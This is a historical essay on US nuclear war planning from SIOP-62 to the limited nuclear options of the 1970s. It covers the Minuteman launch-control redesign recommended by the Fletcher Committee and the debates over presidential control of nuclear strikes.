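The Air Force had cited SAC's computers as a reason to give it the job of preparing the plan, but a Navy inquiry in October 1960 concluded that they performed less than 5 per cent of the targeting work. The Navy had lost the contest for the job and had a motive to belittle the computers, but it described the procedure step by step, with staff handling most of the data manually. Computers therefore contributed little to SIOP-62, and the plan's rigidity came from its assumptions and from the way people had fitted the strikes together.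 Computers did more in the next version of the plan, where they grouped neighbouring installations, searched for the smallest number of aim points and found conflicts in timing.

### What the fourteen options changed

The options in SIOP-62 differed mainly in how much time forces had to prepare. Option 1 used the alert force, which SAC and the other commands kept ready to launch immediately. Options 2 to 13 added aircraft and missiles as crews got them ready over the next 14 hours, and Option 14 used the entire force.

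| Preparation time | Aircraft and missiles ready | Weapons |
|---|---|---|
| None (Option 1) | 1,004 | 1,685 |
| One hour | 1,099 | not given |
| Six hours (Option 7) | 1,658 | not given |
| 14 hours or more (Option 14) | 2,244 | 3,267 |

The figures come from the September 1961 briefing. Other documents differ slightly, probably because the staff revised the plan continually. A cable from April gives 1,706 weapons on 725 aim points for the alert force, and 3,240 weapons on 1,060 aim points for the full force. *New Evidence on the Origins of Overkill* (Burr, 2007) describes an official history that lists 16 options and 1,043 aim points, 706 of them in the Soviet Union.

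A President who chose a lower-numbered option would therefore get a smaller attack, but its purpose would be no narrower. Even the alert force would have struck 130 urban-industrial targets, compared with about 151 for the full force. Estimates of the death toll vary. Unredacted's *U.S. War Plans Would Kill an Estimated 108 Million Soviets* (2011) gives figures of 108 million Soviet, 104 million Chinese and 2.3 million Polish dead. Fred Kaplan, who read the Navy's papers before the government closed them again, gives 175 million Soviet and Chinese dead for the alert force alone and 285 million for the full force.

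The planners had built in one kind of withhold, which let the President spare any or all of the Soviet Union's satellite states, except for "defensive targets". It did not cover China. When General David Shoup, the Marine Corps commandant, asked what would happen if China was not in the war, Power reportedly said he hoped nobody would think of leaving it out, because that would "really screw up the plan". Shoup objected in writing that the plan ignored Eisenhower's policy, which called for attacks on China only as necessary.

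Other omissions were possible in principle. For instance, the briefing told Kennedy that he could order an attack without direct strikes on cities. But it warned of "grave risks", because the planners had designed the attack as a whole and could not rework it quickly once he had given the order.

### Why the timetable was hard to change

The main reason was that the bombers had to fly through Soviet air defences. The planners planned to open corridors for them by destroying the outer defences first. Each wave of aircraft would then bomb its way further in, so later strikes depended on earlier ones.

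A hypothetical case shows what could happen if a President removed one target from the plan. A missile destroys a fighter base at minute 60. One bomber flies through the resulting gap at minute 75 and destroys an anti-aircraft site further in at minute 90. A second bomber needs both gaps to reach its target at minute 110. If the President spares the fighter base because it is close to a city, both bombers meet fighters they had not planned for. The staff could send the second bomber further north, but another command's bomb might be due to explode on that route at minute 108. Delaying the bomber by ten minutes might avoid that explosion but put it in the path of another.

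With 2,244 aircraft and missiles there are about 2.5 million possible pairs. Most would never come near each other, but planners had to find the ones that would. For the next SIOP, the staff sent the details of each flight to the commands on punched cards. The commands returned full flight plans, and a computer then checked them for conflicts. The targeting was essentially finished on 19 April 1962 and the flight plans came back in late May, about five weeks later, which is longer than a President would have in a crisis.

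The same dependence probably explains the exception for defensive targets. Bombers had to cross the satellite states to reach the Soviet Union, so even if Poland was otherwise spared, its air defences would still be bombed. The Joint Chiefs thought they could spare the air defences too, but only if commanders were told early enough to change their plans before the hour of execution.

Holding weapons back was also risky, because a bomber that stayed at its base might not survive the Soviet reply. Launching it under "positive control" gave the President more time. The crew would take off and fly towards the enemy, but turn back unless it received an order to continue. The President could therefore stop a bomber hours after launch, though he could not easily give it a different target.

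### Kennedy's objections and the case for a single plan

On 28 March 1961, four days before SIOP-62 officially took effect, Kennedy sent Congress a special message on the defence budget. He said that civilian authorities would make every decision about using nuclear weapons, in war as well as in peace, and he asked for a command system that was more selective, more deliberate and better protected. One result was the National Military Command System, which served the President and the Secretary of Defense. SIOP-62 formally respected the principle of civilian control, since nobody could carry out the plan without Kennedy's authority. But that authority gave him much less control than his message implied if he could authorise only one large attack.

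In a May memorandum drafted by Daniel Ellsberg, the Deputy Secretary of Defense, Roswell Gilpatric, asked commanders for ways to keep forces in reserve, avoid cities and centres of government, and exclude individual countries from attack. The Joint Chiefs and Power answered that existing plans contained a good deal of flexibility, including the recall of bombers and second targets for most missiles. They agreed that more was desirable, but did not think American forces could yet avoid civilian targets, because too few weapons could survive an attack and strike later.

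General Lyman Lemnitzer, Twining's successor, presented the full case for a single plan to Kennedy on 13 September 1961. He argued that an all-out Soviet attack would wreck headquarters and communications, so officers would need simple instructions. Many options would add to the confusion and might make the United States lose the war. Leaving out some targets would also expose the forces sent against the others. The study behind the plan had found that a force with a 75 to 90 per cent assurance of reaching each target, even after a surprise attack, ought to be enough to deter a general war. Lemnitzer added that the Soviet leaders might not notice American restraint. Most of the targets were military, but many were near cities, and the fallout would kill millions either way.

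The point about confusion holds for a President who is already under attack, but SIOP-62 was also meant for pre-emption, in which the United States would strike first on warning of an imminent Soviet attack. Its headquarters would be intact, and its leaders would have some choice about timing. The difficulty of late changes also does not count against alternatives that planners work out in advance. They could prepare a timetable without China years before a war. This would take a great deal of staff work, but the crews would find the new timetable no more confusing than the original.

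The argument from air defences was strong in 1961, when bombers made up most of the force. It applied less to missiles, which don't need a corridor through the defences, and to submarines, which can wait before firing. McNamara already wanted to replace bombers with missiles. Lemnitzer's doubt about whether anyone would recognise a limited attack is harder to answer. But recognition depended partly on the weapons' size and the height at which they exploded, and the Army and Navy had asked for restrictions on ground-level explosions.

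The Navy's alternative would not necessarily have given Kennedy more control. Burke objected to a "single pre-conceived plan" because separate commanders could adapt to events. He expected so much confusion after the first strikes that those commanders would have to run the war themselves. He and SAC disagreed mostly about which officers would have discretion.

### Kaysen's smaller attack

The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, had given the West until December 1961 to accept a new settlement in Berlin, and East Germany had begun building the wall in August. If fighting broke out there, Kennedy's only options ready to use against the Soviet Union would be conventional forces and SIOP-62. Carl Kaysen, a member of the White House staff, proposed an alternative on 5 September. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Memorandum for General Parker* (1961) described him to the military as a Harvard economist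 said to have "considerable status and influence".

Kaysen wanted the United States to plan for a small surprise attack on the Soviet Union's intercontinental forces. *Strategic Air Planning and Berlin* (1961), a summary by Major William Smith, describes it as a possible substitute for the opening attack of SIOP-62. The Soviet Union had very few long-range missiles, and American intelligence estimated that it had about 20 launch pads. Kaysen thought that sparing Soviet cities would give the survivors a reason to spare American ones and reduce "the irrational urge for revenge". He acknowledged that the plan was risky.

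*New Documents from the Kennedy Administration* (Burr, 2001) reproduces the questions sent to Lemnitzer on 19 September, after Kennedy had received the summary. The questions were whether an attack could leave out cities, government centres, China or eastern Europe, whether a limited first strike was feasible, and what would happen after a false alarm. Kennedy met Power the next day. Power doubted the intelligence on Soviet missiles and said that if general nuclear war became inevitable, the United States should strike first. Kennedy wanted to know how quickly the Soviet missiles could be launched. A week later, Lemnitzer reported that a fuelled missile with an alert crew would need five to ten minutes, and one on routine standby up to three hours.

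That range exposes a weakness in Kaysen's proposal. A surprise attack might destroy missiles that needed three hours to launch, but Soviet crews were likely to be on alert during a confrontation over Berlin. If a few missiles survived, restraint would depend on Khrushchev recognising within minutes that the nuclear explosions on his territory were a limited attack. If Kaysen's plan had worked, it would have killed far fewer people than SIOP-62, but it was also a plan that a President might actually have used, and using it would have started a nuclear war.

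In his reply of 11 October, Lemnitzer defended SIOP-62 as "far better than anything previously in existence". He accepted the need for controlled responses but said that forces unlikely to survive an attack had to be used quickly. He promised that the next plan would be more flexible. Kaysen's option went no further, and Kennedy still had only SIOP-62 when Khrushchev dropped his deadline on 17 October.

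### Five choices in SIOP-63

On 30 October 1961, the Joint Chiefs sent Omaha new guidance that divided the attack into three tasks. Task I was to destroy nuclear forces, Task II was to destroy other military targets outside the cities, and Task III covered military targets inside cities along with selected industry and government centres. The planners combined the tasks into five options.

| Option | Circumstances | Tasks carried out | Tasks held back |
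|---|---|---|---|
| I | American pre-emption | I | II and III |
| II | American pre-emption | I and II | III |
| III | Soviet attack under way | I | II and III |
| IV | Soviet attack under way | I and II | III |
| V | Soviet attack under way | I, II and III | none |

Under any of the options, the President could also spare China or any of the satellite states. He could use the alert force alone, or only SAC and the Polaris submarines. The staff counted as many as 4,000 possible courses of action. The options now differed in purpose, and the President could attack Soviet forces while keeping the threat to Soviet cities in reserve.

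But the plan was still built around the all-out attack, Option V. Where preparations for different options conflicted, the guidance told planners to favour Option V. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *JCS 5056/314*, which set out the plan's format, gave Option V its own volume of strike timings and put the other four options together in another. Option III was the closest thing in the plan to a restrained answer to a Soviet attack, but planners gave it the lowest priority because they thought its use unlikely, and Lemnitzer doubted that anyone would ever order it.

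SIOP-63 was no smaller than its predecessor. When it took effect on 1 August 1962, it had 3,419 weapons, with 3,711 expected by December. One insider later called it "five choices for massive retaliation". The National Security Archive's *US Nuclear War Plan Option Sought Destruction China Soviet Union Viable Societies* (2018) records that a review in June 1964 still required 95 per cent for the most important nuclear targets. McNamara said years later that he could have cut the options back during a crisis, but he never forced a thorough revision. The plan's basic structure lasted until after the Nixon administration's reforms of 1974.

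Kennedy's access to these choices was also uncertain. In an August 1962 memorandum quoted in the Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note*, his naval aide wrote that Lemnitzer had told the President he could not carry out the SIOP without consulting the Department of Defense. For that reason, the President's emergency satchel lacked certain information, which censors have still not released. The staff briefed Kennedy on SIOP-63 on 14 September, six weeks after it took effect and a month before the Cuban missile crisis.

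SAC's own historians thought communications were the main weakness. Choosing among the options during a war required central control, which they expected a nuclear attack to damage severely or destroy. Vice Admiral Edward Parker, who had been Power's deputy on the planning staff, preferred to trust local commanders to do what they could with what they had left.

The plan also left little in reserve. Bombers assigned to cities could wait under some conditions, but the 247 ballistic missiles available in August 1962 were too few to hold any back from the first attack. The new Minuteman would provide many more missiles, but its original launch system fired them in groups of fifty.

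## Minuteman launch control and the 1961 redesign

Minuteman was a solid-fuelled intercontinental missile that could be kept ready in an underground silo and launched within seconds of an order. In 1961 the Air Force planned to have 600 of them in 12 squadrons of 50, and under the original design no one could launch fewer than 50 at a time. The fullest record of the attempt to change this is the Fletcher Committee's *Report on Minuteman Flexibility and Safety Study Group* (1961), a once-secret study by nine scientists, engineers and officials under James Fletcher of the Space General Corporation.

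### Fifty missiles on one network

A squadron's 50 silos had no crews and were spread over a large area. Five control centres each had two officers on duty and ran ten silos, and buried cables connected all 55 sites. SAC could send a launch order to the centres by telephone, by radio or through 465L. The officers chose one of two war plans and turned their keys, and their equipment sent a coded message of 56 binary digits into the cables. Each silo checked the message and relayed it to its neighbours. A valid order that entered the network at any point would therefore reach every silo still connected, even if an attack had cut many cables.

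Each centre's message counted as one vote. When a second centre's message arrived, all the missiles began their countdowns. If only one centre had survived, its vote would take effect after six hours. The two war plans differed only in timing. In a salvo, the whole squadron launched at once, while in a ripple, each missile launched after its own delay of up to half an hour, which technicians had set beforehand.

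The targets were just as hard to change. Technicians turned the missile by hand until it pointed roughly the right way, aligned its guidance precisely using a star, and stored about 60 numbers describing the target in its computer. After that, the missile could only be launched at that target, after a preset delay. A President could hold back whole squadrons, or have technicians visit the silos and change the targets if there was time, but could not launch just one missile or a few.

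The committee compared a squadron to "one big digital computer carrying out an operation of 50 missiles". About 1,000 wires ran from each control centre, and the same cables carried tests, maintenance reports and launch commands. In SAGE, an operator assigned each interceptor to a bomber, whereas planners assigned every Minuteman missile its target before the crew came on duty. The network only had to get the launch order to every missile.

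### From Rubel's memorandum to the Fletcher Committee

John Rubel, a senior official in the Pentagon's research directorate, wrote to the Air Force about Minuteman on 2 November 1960. Five weeks later, his objections reached General Bernard Schriever, who ran the Air Force's weapons development, in a staff memorandum under the heading "Minuteman Operational Characteristics of Concern to DOD". When Rubel wrote, Kennedy had not yet won the election and the Joint Chiefs had not approved SIOP-62, so the challenge to the 50-missile launch began before the new administration had a strategy that required an alternative.

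McNamara took up the issue within three months of becoming Secretary of Defense, in a memorandum to the Secretary of the Air Force dated 15 April 1961 on "Minuteman Flexibility". By 14 July the subject had become "Minuteman Flexibility and Safety", and 12 days later the Air Force gave the committee its terms of reference. The two were linked because a network that could not launch fewer than 50 missiles at a time might also launch that many by accident.

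The committee had to assess ways of launching missiles selectively and assigning each missile more than one target, including the cost and earliest date for each. Nobody told the committee why the Pentagon wanted this flexibility, so its members worked out the reasons themselves and admitted that a better-qualified group should redo that analysis.

### One missile or fifty

Selective launch is the ability to fire one chosen missile or group while the rest stay in place. The committee wanted it mainly because it thought the greatest danger in any conflict was escalation to a full nuclear exchange, and that a war plan should make this harder. The two sides had tacitly limited the war in Korea, and they might do the same after a few nuclear explosions. Two weeks before the committee reported, Lemnitzer had told Kennedy that Soviet leaders might not notice American restraint. The committee had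 no answer to that, but if the smallest possible strike was 50 missiles, the United States could show very little restraint in the first place.

The case for a salvo, the launch of a whole group of missiles on one command, rested largely on missile defence. A defence can engage only a limited number of warheads at once, so an attacker wants them to arrive together. Against a system like the American Nike-Zeus, then in development, they would have to arrive within about 30 seconds of one another. Crews in scattered control centres could hardly coordinate that after a nuclear attack, but a single command might make it possible. A salvo would also get the missiles out of the ground before more Soviet warheads landed on them.

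The committee accepted both points, although it doubted that many targets would call for such an attack. It treated the salvo as a special case of selective launch, since equipment that can fire missiles individually can also fire all 50. SAC could therefore have selective launch without giving up the salvo, provided the Air Force was willing to pay and wait for the equipment.

At first the committee was puzzled that each missile had to launch within two minutes of the alert signal, because haste made it easier for an "impetuous" officer to cause a disaster. The best reason it found for the requirement was again survival. But it argued that leaders did not have to decide quickly just because the missiles could launch quickly. A leader could wait, even through an attack, and then want the force to act at once. The committee said the missiles should be "reactive to decision".

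McNamara apparently agreed. *Launch on Warning* (Burr, 2001) cites a witness who remembered McNamara angrily telling Schriever that the United States would never launch on warning while he and Kennedy were in office, even if that meant buying 10,000 Minutemen. But the Air Force's targets were a reason to launch early. By August 1964 it wanted Minuteman to cover 600 "time-urgent" targets, including Soviet bomber bases and missile sites, and these were worth hitting only before the bombers and missiles had left.

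A second target for each missile would add less choice than it might seem, because the committee expected planners to use the second targets to cover each important place with two missiles rather than to extend the list. Planners would want a backup because some missiles were expected to fail. According to Burr, the Air Force assigned an average of 1.67 missiles to each target in the same 1964 plan for this reason, a ratio that would fit a success rate of about 60 per cent. At that rate, a single missile fired by the President as a warning would have had about a 40 per cent chance of failing.

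The committee also considered how to stop a launch order. It saw little military value in interrupting a ripple once missiles could be launched selectively, but it saw a safety value if word came that SAC had sent the wrong plan or that the first missile had been launched by accident. The original design already had an inhibit command to suspend a launch order, but the committee found a dangerous flaw in it. After one centre ordered a launch and another inhibited it, the squadron remained "cocked", and a single further order from a different centre would launch all 50 missiles. Someone had to visit every silo to return the squadron to normal.

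The designers chose this arrangement because an inhibit command that blocked every later order would let one disloyal officer disable the squadron. But as a result, an attempt to stop a launch removed the need for a second vote. The committee expected the officers to be "quite trigger happy" after a launch order and a cancellation, and pointed out that one deranged officer could then launch the missiles alone. It wanted the silos to reset themselves after a short delay.

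### The competing designs

Boeing and John Bower of the RAND Corporation, a research institute that worked for the Air Force, made the proposal known as Boeing/Bower. The officers would dial a target's number, and the missile that held that target would launch. Each missile could store six targets if engineers deleted the automatic calibration program from its computer, but all six had to lie within ten degrees of the missile's existing alignment. A launch order from one centre would expire after about five minutes unless a second centre confirmed it. Any centre could also check the condition of the whole squadron, which the committee considered a first step towards giving a commander the information needed for flexible use.

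STL Four, the fourth alternative that the contractor STL presented, added six binary digits to the launch message, giving 64 launch options. Options 1 to 50 each fired one missile, and the other 14 fired groups chosen in advance. The officers separately chose target A or target B, so "32B" meant that missile 32 would fly to its second target.

The third approach began as a safety measure. The committee wanted a second, independent permission before any missile could launch. It first considered putting one or more people in a hardened room beside each silo, with a switch that cut the power to the igniter and the silo door. The Air Force's Ballistic Systems Division, which managed the programme, replied that staffing 600 silos around the clock would double the missile's operating cost over five years, and that the people would be difficult to protect from a nuclear attack. The committee then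 considered moving the switches further away, to an officer controlling ten missiles or a wing commander controlling 150. Each move would have saved money but lengthened the cable that a saboteur could attack.

It settled on a launch enable system, with switches in the existing control centres. The silos already contained a switch that technicians used to make the missile safe during maintenance. Engineers would add a motor to it and connect it to the Support Information Network, or SIN, separate circuits that reported on the silos' condition. A continuous tone from the control centre would hold each missile in the safe position. To enable a missile, an officer would open a locked enclosure and turn off the tone for that silo. The ordinary launch order would still go to all 50 silos, but only the enabled missiles would respond. Turning the tone back on would make a missile safe again after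 a delay, so a commander could withdraw permission until the launch began.

The SIN design came in two versions, with two or six targets per missile. The table gives the committee's ratings alongside the original system.

| Design | Targets per missile | Smallest launch | Protection against accidental launch of one missile | Earliest introduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1 | 50 missiles | Unsatisfactory | Already in production |
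| Boeing/Bower | 6 | 1 missile | Unsatisfactory | Fifth wing |
| SIN-Two | 2 | 1 missile | Satisfactory | Main features in first wing, the rest in second |
| SIN-Six | 6 | 1 missile | Satisfactory | Main features in first wing, the rest in second |
| STL Four | 2 | 1 missile | Unsatisfactory | Third wing |

The committee chose SIN-Six for immediate use. It ranked the SIN versions as the cheapest, although it could not check the contractor's figures, and they were also the easiest to add to finished squadrons. It wanted a completely new command system from the fifth wing onwards, and another committee to review the design before anyone built it.

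SIN offered precise control before an attack, but Boeing/Bower would have been better for fighting a limited war after one. With SIN, each centre controlled only its own ten missiles, and a missile became enabled if its cable was cut. The designers chose this because otherwise one explosion at a control centre could have disabled ten missiles. If a President ordered the launch of two missiles after an attack had destroyed one of a squadron's five centres, that centre's ten missiles would already be enabled and would respond to the same order, so 12 would launch. If the attack had destroyed four centres, the smallest possible launch would be 40 missiles.

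### Safety rules for people and for machines

The Pentagon's nuclear safety directive of June 1960 dealt mainly with how people handled weapons. The Fletcher Committee found that Minuteman satisfied it fairly well, and concluded that the directive was inadequate. A commander can change an unsafe human procedure with a new instruction, but changing a machine takes much longer. The directive called for a safety study shortly before a system became operational. A study at that stage might catch careless handling, but it would come far too late to alter a network already in the ground. The committee thought such studies needed about three years' lead time.

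The Air Force made this harder by developing, testing and producing Minuteman simultaneously to save time. SAC had contributed its requirements early, but the Secretary of Defense's staff and the President's science advisers had not. The committee believed that designers could have included all of its safety features two or three years earlier. By the time civilian officials asked for more control, each request meant changing hardware that was already committed.

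The committee's other general finding was that very small calculated probabilities of an accident had "very little meaning". The specification for one piece of equipment allowed a 1 in 10²⁵ chance of failure, but the committee replied that the chance of having overlooked the worst kind of failure was probably much higher. Suppose engineers calculate a risk of 1 in 10 billion from the faults they know about. If there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that they have missed a fault, and such a fault would cause a launch one time in 100, the overall risk is about 1 in 100,000. That is 100,000 times the calculated figure, and better components would hardly reduce it.

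A mechanical wheel in each silo's decoder made the last check of the firing code. It advanced one step for each correct digit and went back to the start after a wrong one. The code had 18 binary digits, giving 2¹⁸, or 262,144, possible codes, and the wheel could try about ten a second. The committee estimated that a random electrical signal at the wheel would probably trigger a launch in about 15 hours. The arithmetic supports this, since 15 hours allows 540,000 tries and gives about an 87 per cent chance of hitting the code. Noise from outside the silo would first have to pass checks on a much longer message, which the committee considered long enough to be safe. A fault inside the equipment might bypass those checks, much as noise on a dead line had imitated a fire command in Earnest's BOMARC story. The proposed remedy was a pause of at least a minute after each wrong code, which would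 raise the average time to hit the code by chance from about seven hours to about six months.

Human actions could also invalidate the calculations. A technician working alone at a silo could read the launch codes from its decoders and, given enough time, generate the two votes needed to fire the squadron. The committee wanted the equipment to erase the codes when anyone opened it. It also questioned multiplying the probabilities of separate human failures as if they were independent, noting that aircraft hijackings and attacks on police officers tend to come in clusters. It worried about the launch officers, professionals whose job was waiting to turn a switch and for whom "the well done job is doing nothing". It asked for a wall between the two officers in each centre so that neither could coerce the other during a launch.

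These findings apply to any automated weapon whose designers calculate its safety from a list of known faults. The committee argued for a separate enabling order because it might stop a launch whose cause nobody had foreseen. The committee did not claim that an accidental launch was likely, and it had no operating record from which to estimate the likelihood.

### SAC's timetable and what the Air Force built

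The first missile was due in July 1962 and the first wing of 150 in July 1963, with another wing every three months after that. A major design change could take two years to test and deploy to a squadron. Delaying one wing by three months would keep 150 missiles out of service that long.

SAC complained to Schriever on 9 December 1961 about the impact of what it called the Fletcher Committee program change, and sent another message, headed "Minuteman Schedule Impact on SAC", on 9 January 1962. The index to the committee's files records only the subjects of these messages, so it shows that SAC was concerned about delay but not that it opposed selective launch in principle. Civilian officials were still pursuing the matter, and between the two messages Gilpatric wrote to the Secretary of the Air Force about Minuteman's safety, flexibility and "extended survivability".

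The first Minutemen became available in October 1962, in the middle of the Cuban missile crisis. The committee had warned that the period between the first missile and the first 50 would be "extremely dangerous" because several of the squadron's safety rules would not yet be in effect. On 26 October Eugene Zuckert, the Secretary of the Air Force, assured Kennedy that SAC was deploying the missiles in Montana under unusual safety conditions and would need hours to launch them. Burr writes that this was wrong and that SAC could have launched the missiles immediately. Zuckert added that, once the first 20 were on normal alert, SAC could launch all of them in 30 seconds.

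Later versions of Minuteman kept the separate enabling order and the two votes. Crews send the missiles coded enabling commands and then a message that identifies the war plan, before turning their keys. According to the National Park Service's *Countdown to Doomsday*, which describes the procedure at a preserved control centre, the launch switches were 12 feet apart so that one officer could not turn both keys, and a second vote had to come from another centre or an aircraft. The missiles would all be on their way in less than five minutes.

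The new ground system that the committee wanted for the fifth wing arrived with the sixth, and the Air Force later rebuilt most of the earlier wings similarly. The Air Force also gained the ability to launch missiles selectively instead of only in groups of fifty, which made it possible to use some Minutemen for emergency communications. By the early 1970s, six carried radio transmitters instead of warheads so that SAC's commander could broadcast orders from them in flight if other communications failed.

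Minuteman III software still separates targets, plans and launch commands. Air Force Global Strike Command's *AFGSCI13-5206* (2026), an instruction on maintaining the missile, lists separate programs for targeting, execution plans and the crews' consoles.

### Counting the choices

Simple arithmetic shows how much the redesign enlarged a President's choice. If each of 12 squadrons either launches or stays, there are 2¹², or 4,096, possible selections, including launching nothing. The planning staff counted about as many courses of action in SIOP-63. But every selection other than launching nothing includes at least 50 missiles.

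If each of a squadron's 50 missiles can be launched or held separately, there are 2⁵⁰ possible selections, or about 1.1 quadrillion. The 50 selections that use just one missile matter more to a leader who wants a graded response than nearly all the rest. STL Four could order any of those 50 directly with only 64 options, and could build up other combinations through a series of orders. The size of the smallest possible strike is therefore a better measure of political control than the number of combinations.

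The committee also worried about the number of combinations. It suspected that choosing among them would be a formidable problem even before anyone used the flexibility it was recommending. It wrote that "it is not clear how the decision making authority can make appropriate decisions" when each missile could go to any of several targets. The communications above the squadrons carried simple orders to execute plans already prepared, and the committee saw no sign that anyone intended to change them. A missile might store six targets, but an order from Washington could not specify which one to strike.

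Preparing a short menu of options would solve part of this, and planners have done so ever since, but whoever writes the menu then makes most of the choices. The alternative is to give the leader more information about which missiles have survived and what they have destroyed. The engineers found that none of the four designs could supply this information for missiles whose own control centre had been lost. The committee also asked what safety measures governed the chain of decision above the launch officer, but that question was outside its terms of reference, and its report doesn't answer it.

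### Permission built into the weapon

The enabling order separated permission to launch from the launch itself, but military officers would control both, and the arrangement included no role for the President. The designers suggested that crews might need a four-letter code to reach the enabling switches, and that the wing commander or SAC could control access.

A permissive action link applies the same principle to the weapon itself with a coded lock. Without one, political control depends on officers refusing to act until they receive a valid order, and on nobody else seizing the weapon. In June 1962 Kennedy ordered these locks for American nuclear weapons in Europe, where the risk of losing physical control of a weapon was greater than in a Montana silo.

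The lock enforces the President's authority only if the codes cannot be released until the President decides. If a military headquarters can release them on its own, the lock protects against a rogue crew but not against that headquarters.

The military objection to permissive action links is that the code may never reach a loyal crew. If an enemy could disable intact weapons by destroying the leadership, a lock meant to prevent unauthorised war might invite a surprise attack. The SIN engineers faced a smaller version of the same problem, but their enabling system released the missile when the connection failed, whereas a permissive action link stays locked. Handing out codes early reduces the military risk but gives up some of the control the lock was meant to provide.

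Neither device lets a leader choose the size of a strike. An unlocking code can prevent or permit the use of a weapon, but a small strike also requires a plan, prepared in advance, that uses only a few weapons. Minuteman's new launch controls made such a plan technically possible, but the SIOP did not yet contain one.

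## Limited nuclear options, 1968 to 1983

When Richard Nixon became President in January 1969, the U.S. nuclear war plan, the SIOP, still contained no small attack. It offered five options, and in the early 1970s versions the smallest used 2,500 warheads, according to the Office of the Historian's *Summary Report of the Inter-Agency Working Group on NSSM 169* (1973). Regional commanders had contingency plans for using fewer weapons, and their staffs could have prepared more such plans, but no national document specified what a limited attack should achieve. Nixon and Jimmy Carter each issued a directive to fill that gap. They wanted a President to be able to order strikes in steps, with pauses during which the enemy might back down.

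### What officials thought a limited war would need

The Soviet Union was by then close to matching the American arsenal, so a threat to answer a small attack with thousands of warheads was becoming hard to believe. Nixon told Congress in 1971 that he must not be "limited to the indiscriminate mass destruction of enemy civilians" as his only response. A draft presidential memorandum of early 1969, which Wainstein and colleagues quote, concluded that the United States had enough weapons to respond selectively but lacked the necessary planning and command system.

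Officials concluded that a President fighting a limited nuclear war would need to launch small attacks, learn which American targets the enemy had hit and how badly, negotiate an end to it, keep control of the remaining forces and deal with other countries, all from a command centre that was still working. David Packard, the Deputy Secretary of Defense, also considered buying computers and programs that could plan new selective strikes during a crisis.

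In a worldwide exercise in 1967, staffs were slow to process requests to release individual nuclear weapons, and commanders then took a long time to reformat each decision and send it on. A review for the White House in 1969 found that planning a new strike was slow and that nobody could get accurate pictures of a struck target within a week. No command post was both equipped to run a limited war and likely to survive an attack.

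A 1971 study found no basis for the common assumption that the system could at least support a decision to carry out the SIOP. According to the study, the President might have to decide "virtually in the blind". In February 1972 a Pentagon official reported that the Soviet Union could stop the launch order from reaching 80 per cent of American strategic forces by using less than 1 per cent of its own. Spending about $4 billion over five to ten years might raise the share of Soviet forces needed to 10 per cent and lower the share of American forces cut off to 50 per cent.

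One way around the problem was to assume that in a limited war each side would leave the other's command centres alone. Wainstein and colleagues suspect that this was part of the idea's appeal, because officials had failed for years to find a way of protecting the President. But the assumption depended on an understanding with the Soviet Union that did not exist. Reviewers who began work in mid-1971 judged Soviet sensors good enough to tell a small attack from a large one, but could not predict how Soviet leaders would respond. If those leaders had a policy of launch on warning, or no plans for a limited war, even a very selective American first strike might bring an all-out reply. The reviewers listed eight questions, the first being whether flexible response was national policy at all, and all eight were still unanswered in May 1972.

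### Strike, pause and bargain

Much of the theory came from the economist Thomas Schelling. In *Arms and Influence* (1966) he distinguished using force to take something from using it to hurt. Hurting an enemy gives bargaining power only if there is more pain to come and the enemy can avoid it by giving way. The targets a limited strike leaves standing therefore matter more than the ones it destroys. The two sides may be unable to talk, so the limits have to be obvious without discussion, such as stopping at a national border or sparing cities.

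Schelling also thought that a threat could work because neither side fully controlled what happened next. A leader who cannot credibly threaten all-out war can still take a step that makes one more likely. On this view, some loss of control puts useful pressure on the enemy, whereas the Pentagon's planners wanted to lose as little control as possible.

Herman Kahn, another civilian strategist, arranged the possible steps into a ladder of 44 rungs in *On Escalation* (1965). The ladder runs from a nominal crisis to a "spasm" of uncontrolled firing. More than half of the rungs lie above the threshold of nuclear use, and Kahn marked further thresholds where both sides might stop. Researchers have since applied similar scales to language models in simulated crises. Kahn offered the ladder as a metaphor rather than a prediction. Its weakness as a guide to planning is that the enemy may rank the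 same steps differently. An enemy general could place a strike on a few of his airfields much higher on the ladder than the President who ordered it did.

### NSDM-242 and the four kinds of option

In May 1972, a Pentagon panel led by research director John Foster sent the Secretary of Defense a first draft of new guidance, according to the Department of Defense's *US Policy for Employment of Nuclear Weapons*. An interagency group took over the work in 1973. Nixon issued National Security Decision Memorandum 242 (NSDM-242) on 17 January 1974, according to the Office of the Historian.

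In *Secretary Brown's Response to Questions on Our Nuclear War Procedures and Doctrine*, Carter's national security adviser, Brzezinski, later passed on a 1977 report by the Secretary of Defense, Harold Brown, that explained the reasoning in detail. The interagency group had concluded that a threat of massive retaliation was credible only as a response to a very large attack. Attacking Soviet missiles would no longer do much to protect American cities, because the missiles were in hardened silos or at sea. The best remaining way to limit the damage was to end the war early. A memorandum drafted for Nixon, in *Foreign Relations of the United States*, adds another motive, which was that the new policy would help to justify nuclear arms programmes to Congress.

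In *Strategic Forces* (1974), Secretary of Defense James Schlesinger publicly argued for choices "other than suicide or surrender". A month later he issued detailed instructions in the Office of the Secretary of Defense's *Policy Guidance for the Employment of Nuclear Weapons* (1974), which required four kinds of option.

| Kind of option | What it would attack | Where planners kept it |
|---|---|---|
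| Major attack | Military forces, national leadership and the resources needed for recovery | SIOP |
| Selected attack | One part of a major attack, such as the nuclear forces that threatened the United States | SIOP |
| Limited nuclear option | A small number of fixed targets | Commanders' contingency plans |
| Regional nuclear option | Advancing enemy forces, using weapons already in the region | Commanders' contingency plans |

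Planners had to give each limited attack "escalation boundaries" that the enemy could recognise. They also had to keep other attacks in reserve for long periods and still be able to carry them out, so that the enemy would have something to lose. The guidance let planners withhold attacks on cities, whole countries, the national government, the military high command and the sensors that would show Soviet leaders what kind of attack they faced. Under the guidance, it was acceptable that these constraints might make the forces somewhat less effective.

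The SIOP itself changed less than the policy did. The first version under the new policy took two years to prepare, and analysts expected it to kill only about 2 per cent fewer Soviet citizens than the previous version. Planners now targeted political, economic and military institutions instead of the population, but most people lived near those institutions. The main change was the addition of a set of smaller plans outside the SIOP.

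### A strike on four airfields

The guidance was demanding. In a hypothetical case set in the late 1970s, Soviet divisions invade Iran, and the President wants to destroy four airfields in the Caucasus that support the invasion, then wait 24 hours for a Soviet reply.

The quickest way to prepare the strike is to use a plan that a regional commander has already made. That plan will probably have a military purpose, and it may also cover two supply depots because hitting them would slow the invasion further. Brown admitted that most of the limited options had turned out this way. Planners could estimate damage well but had no useful criteria for judging political effect, which they might not understand until a crisis had begun.

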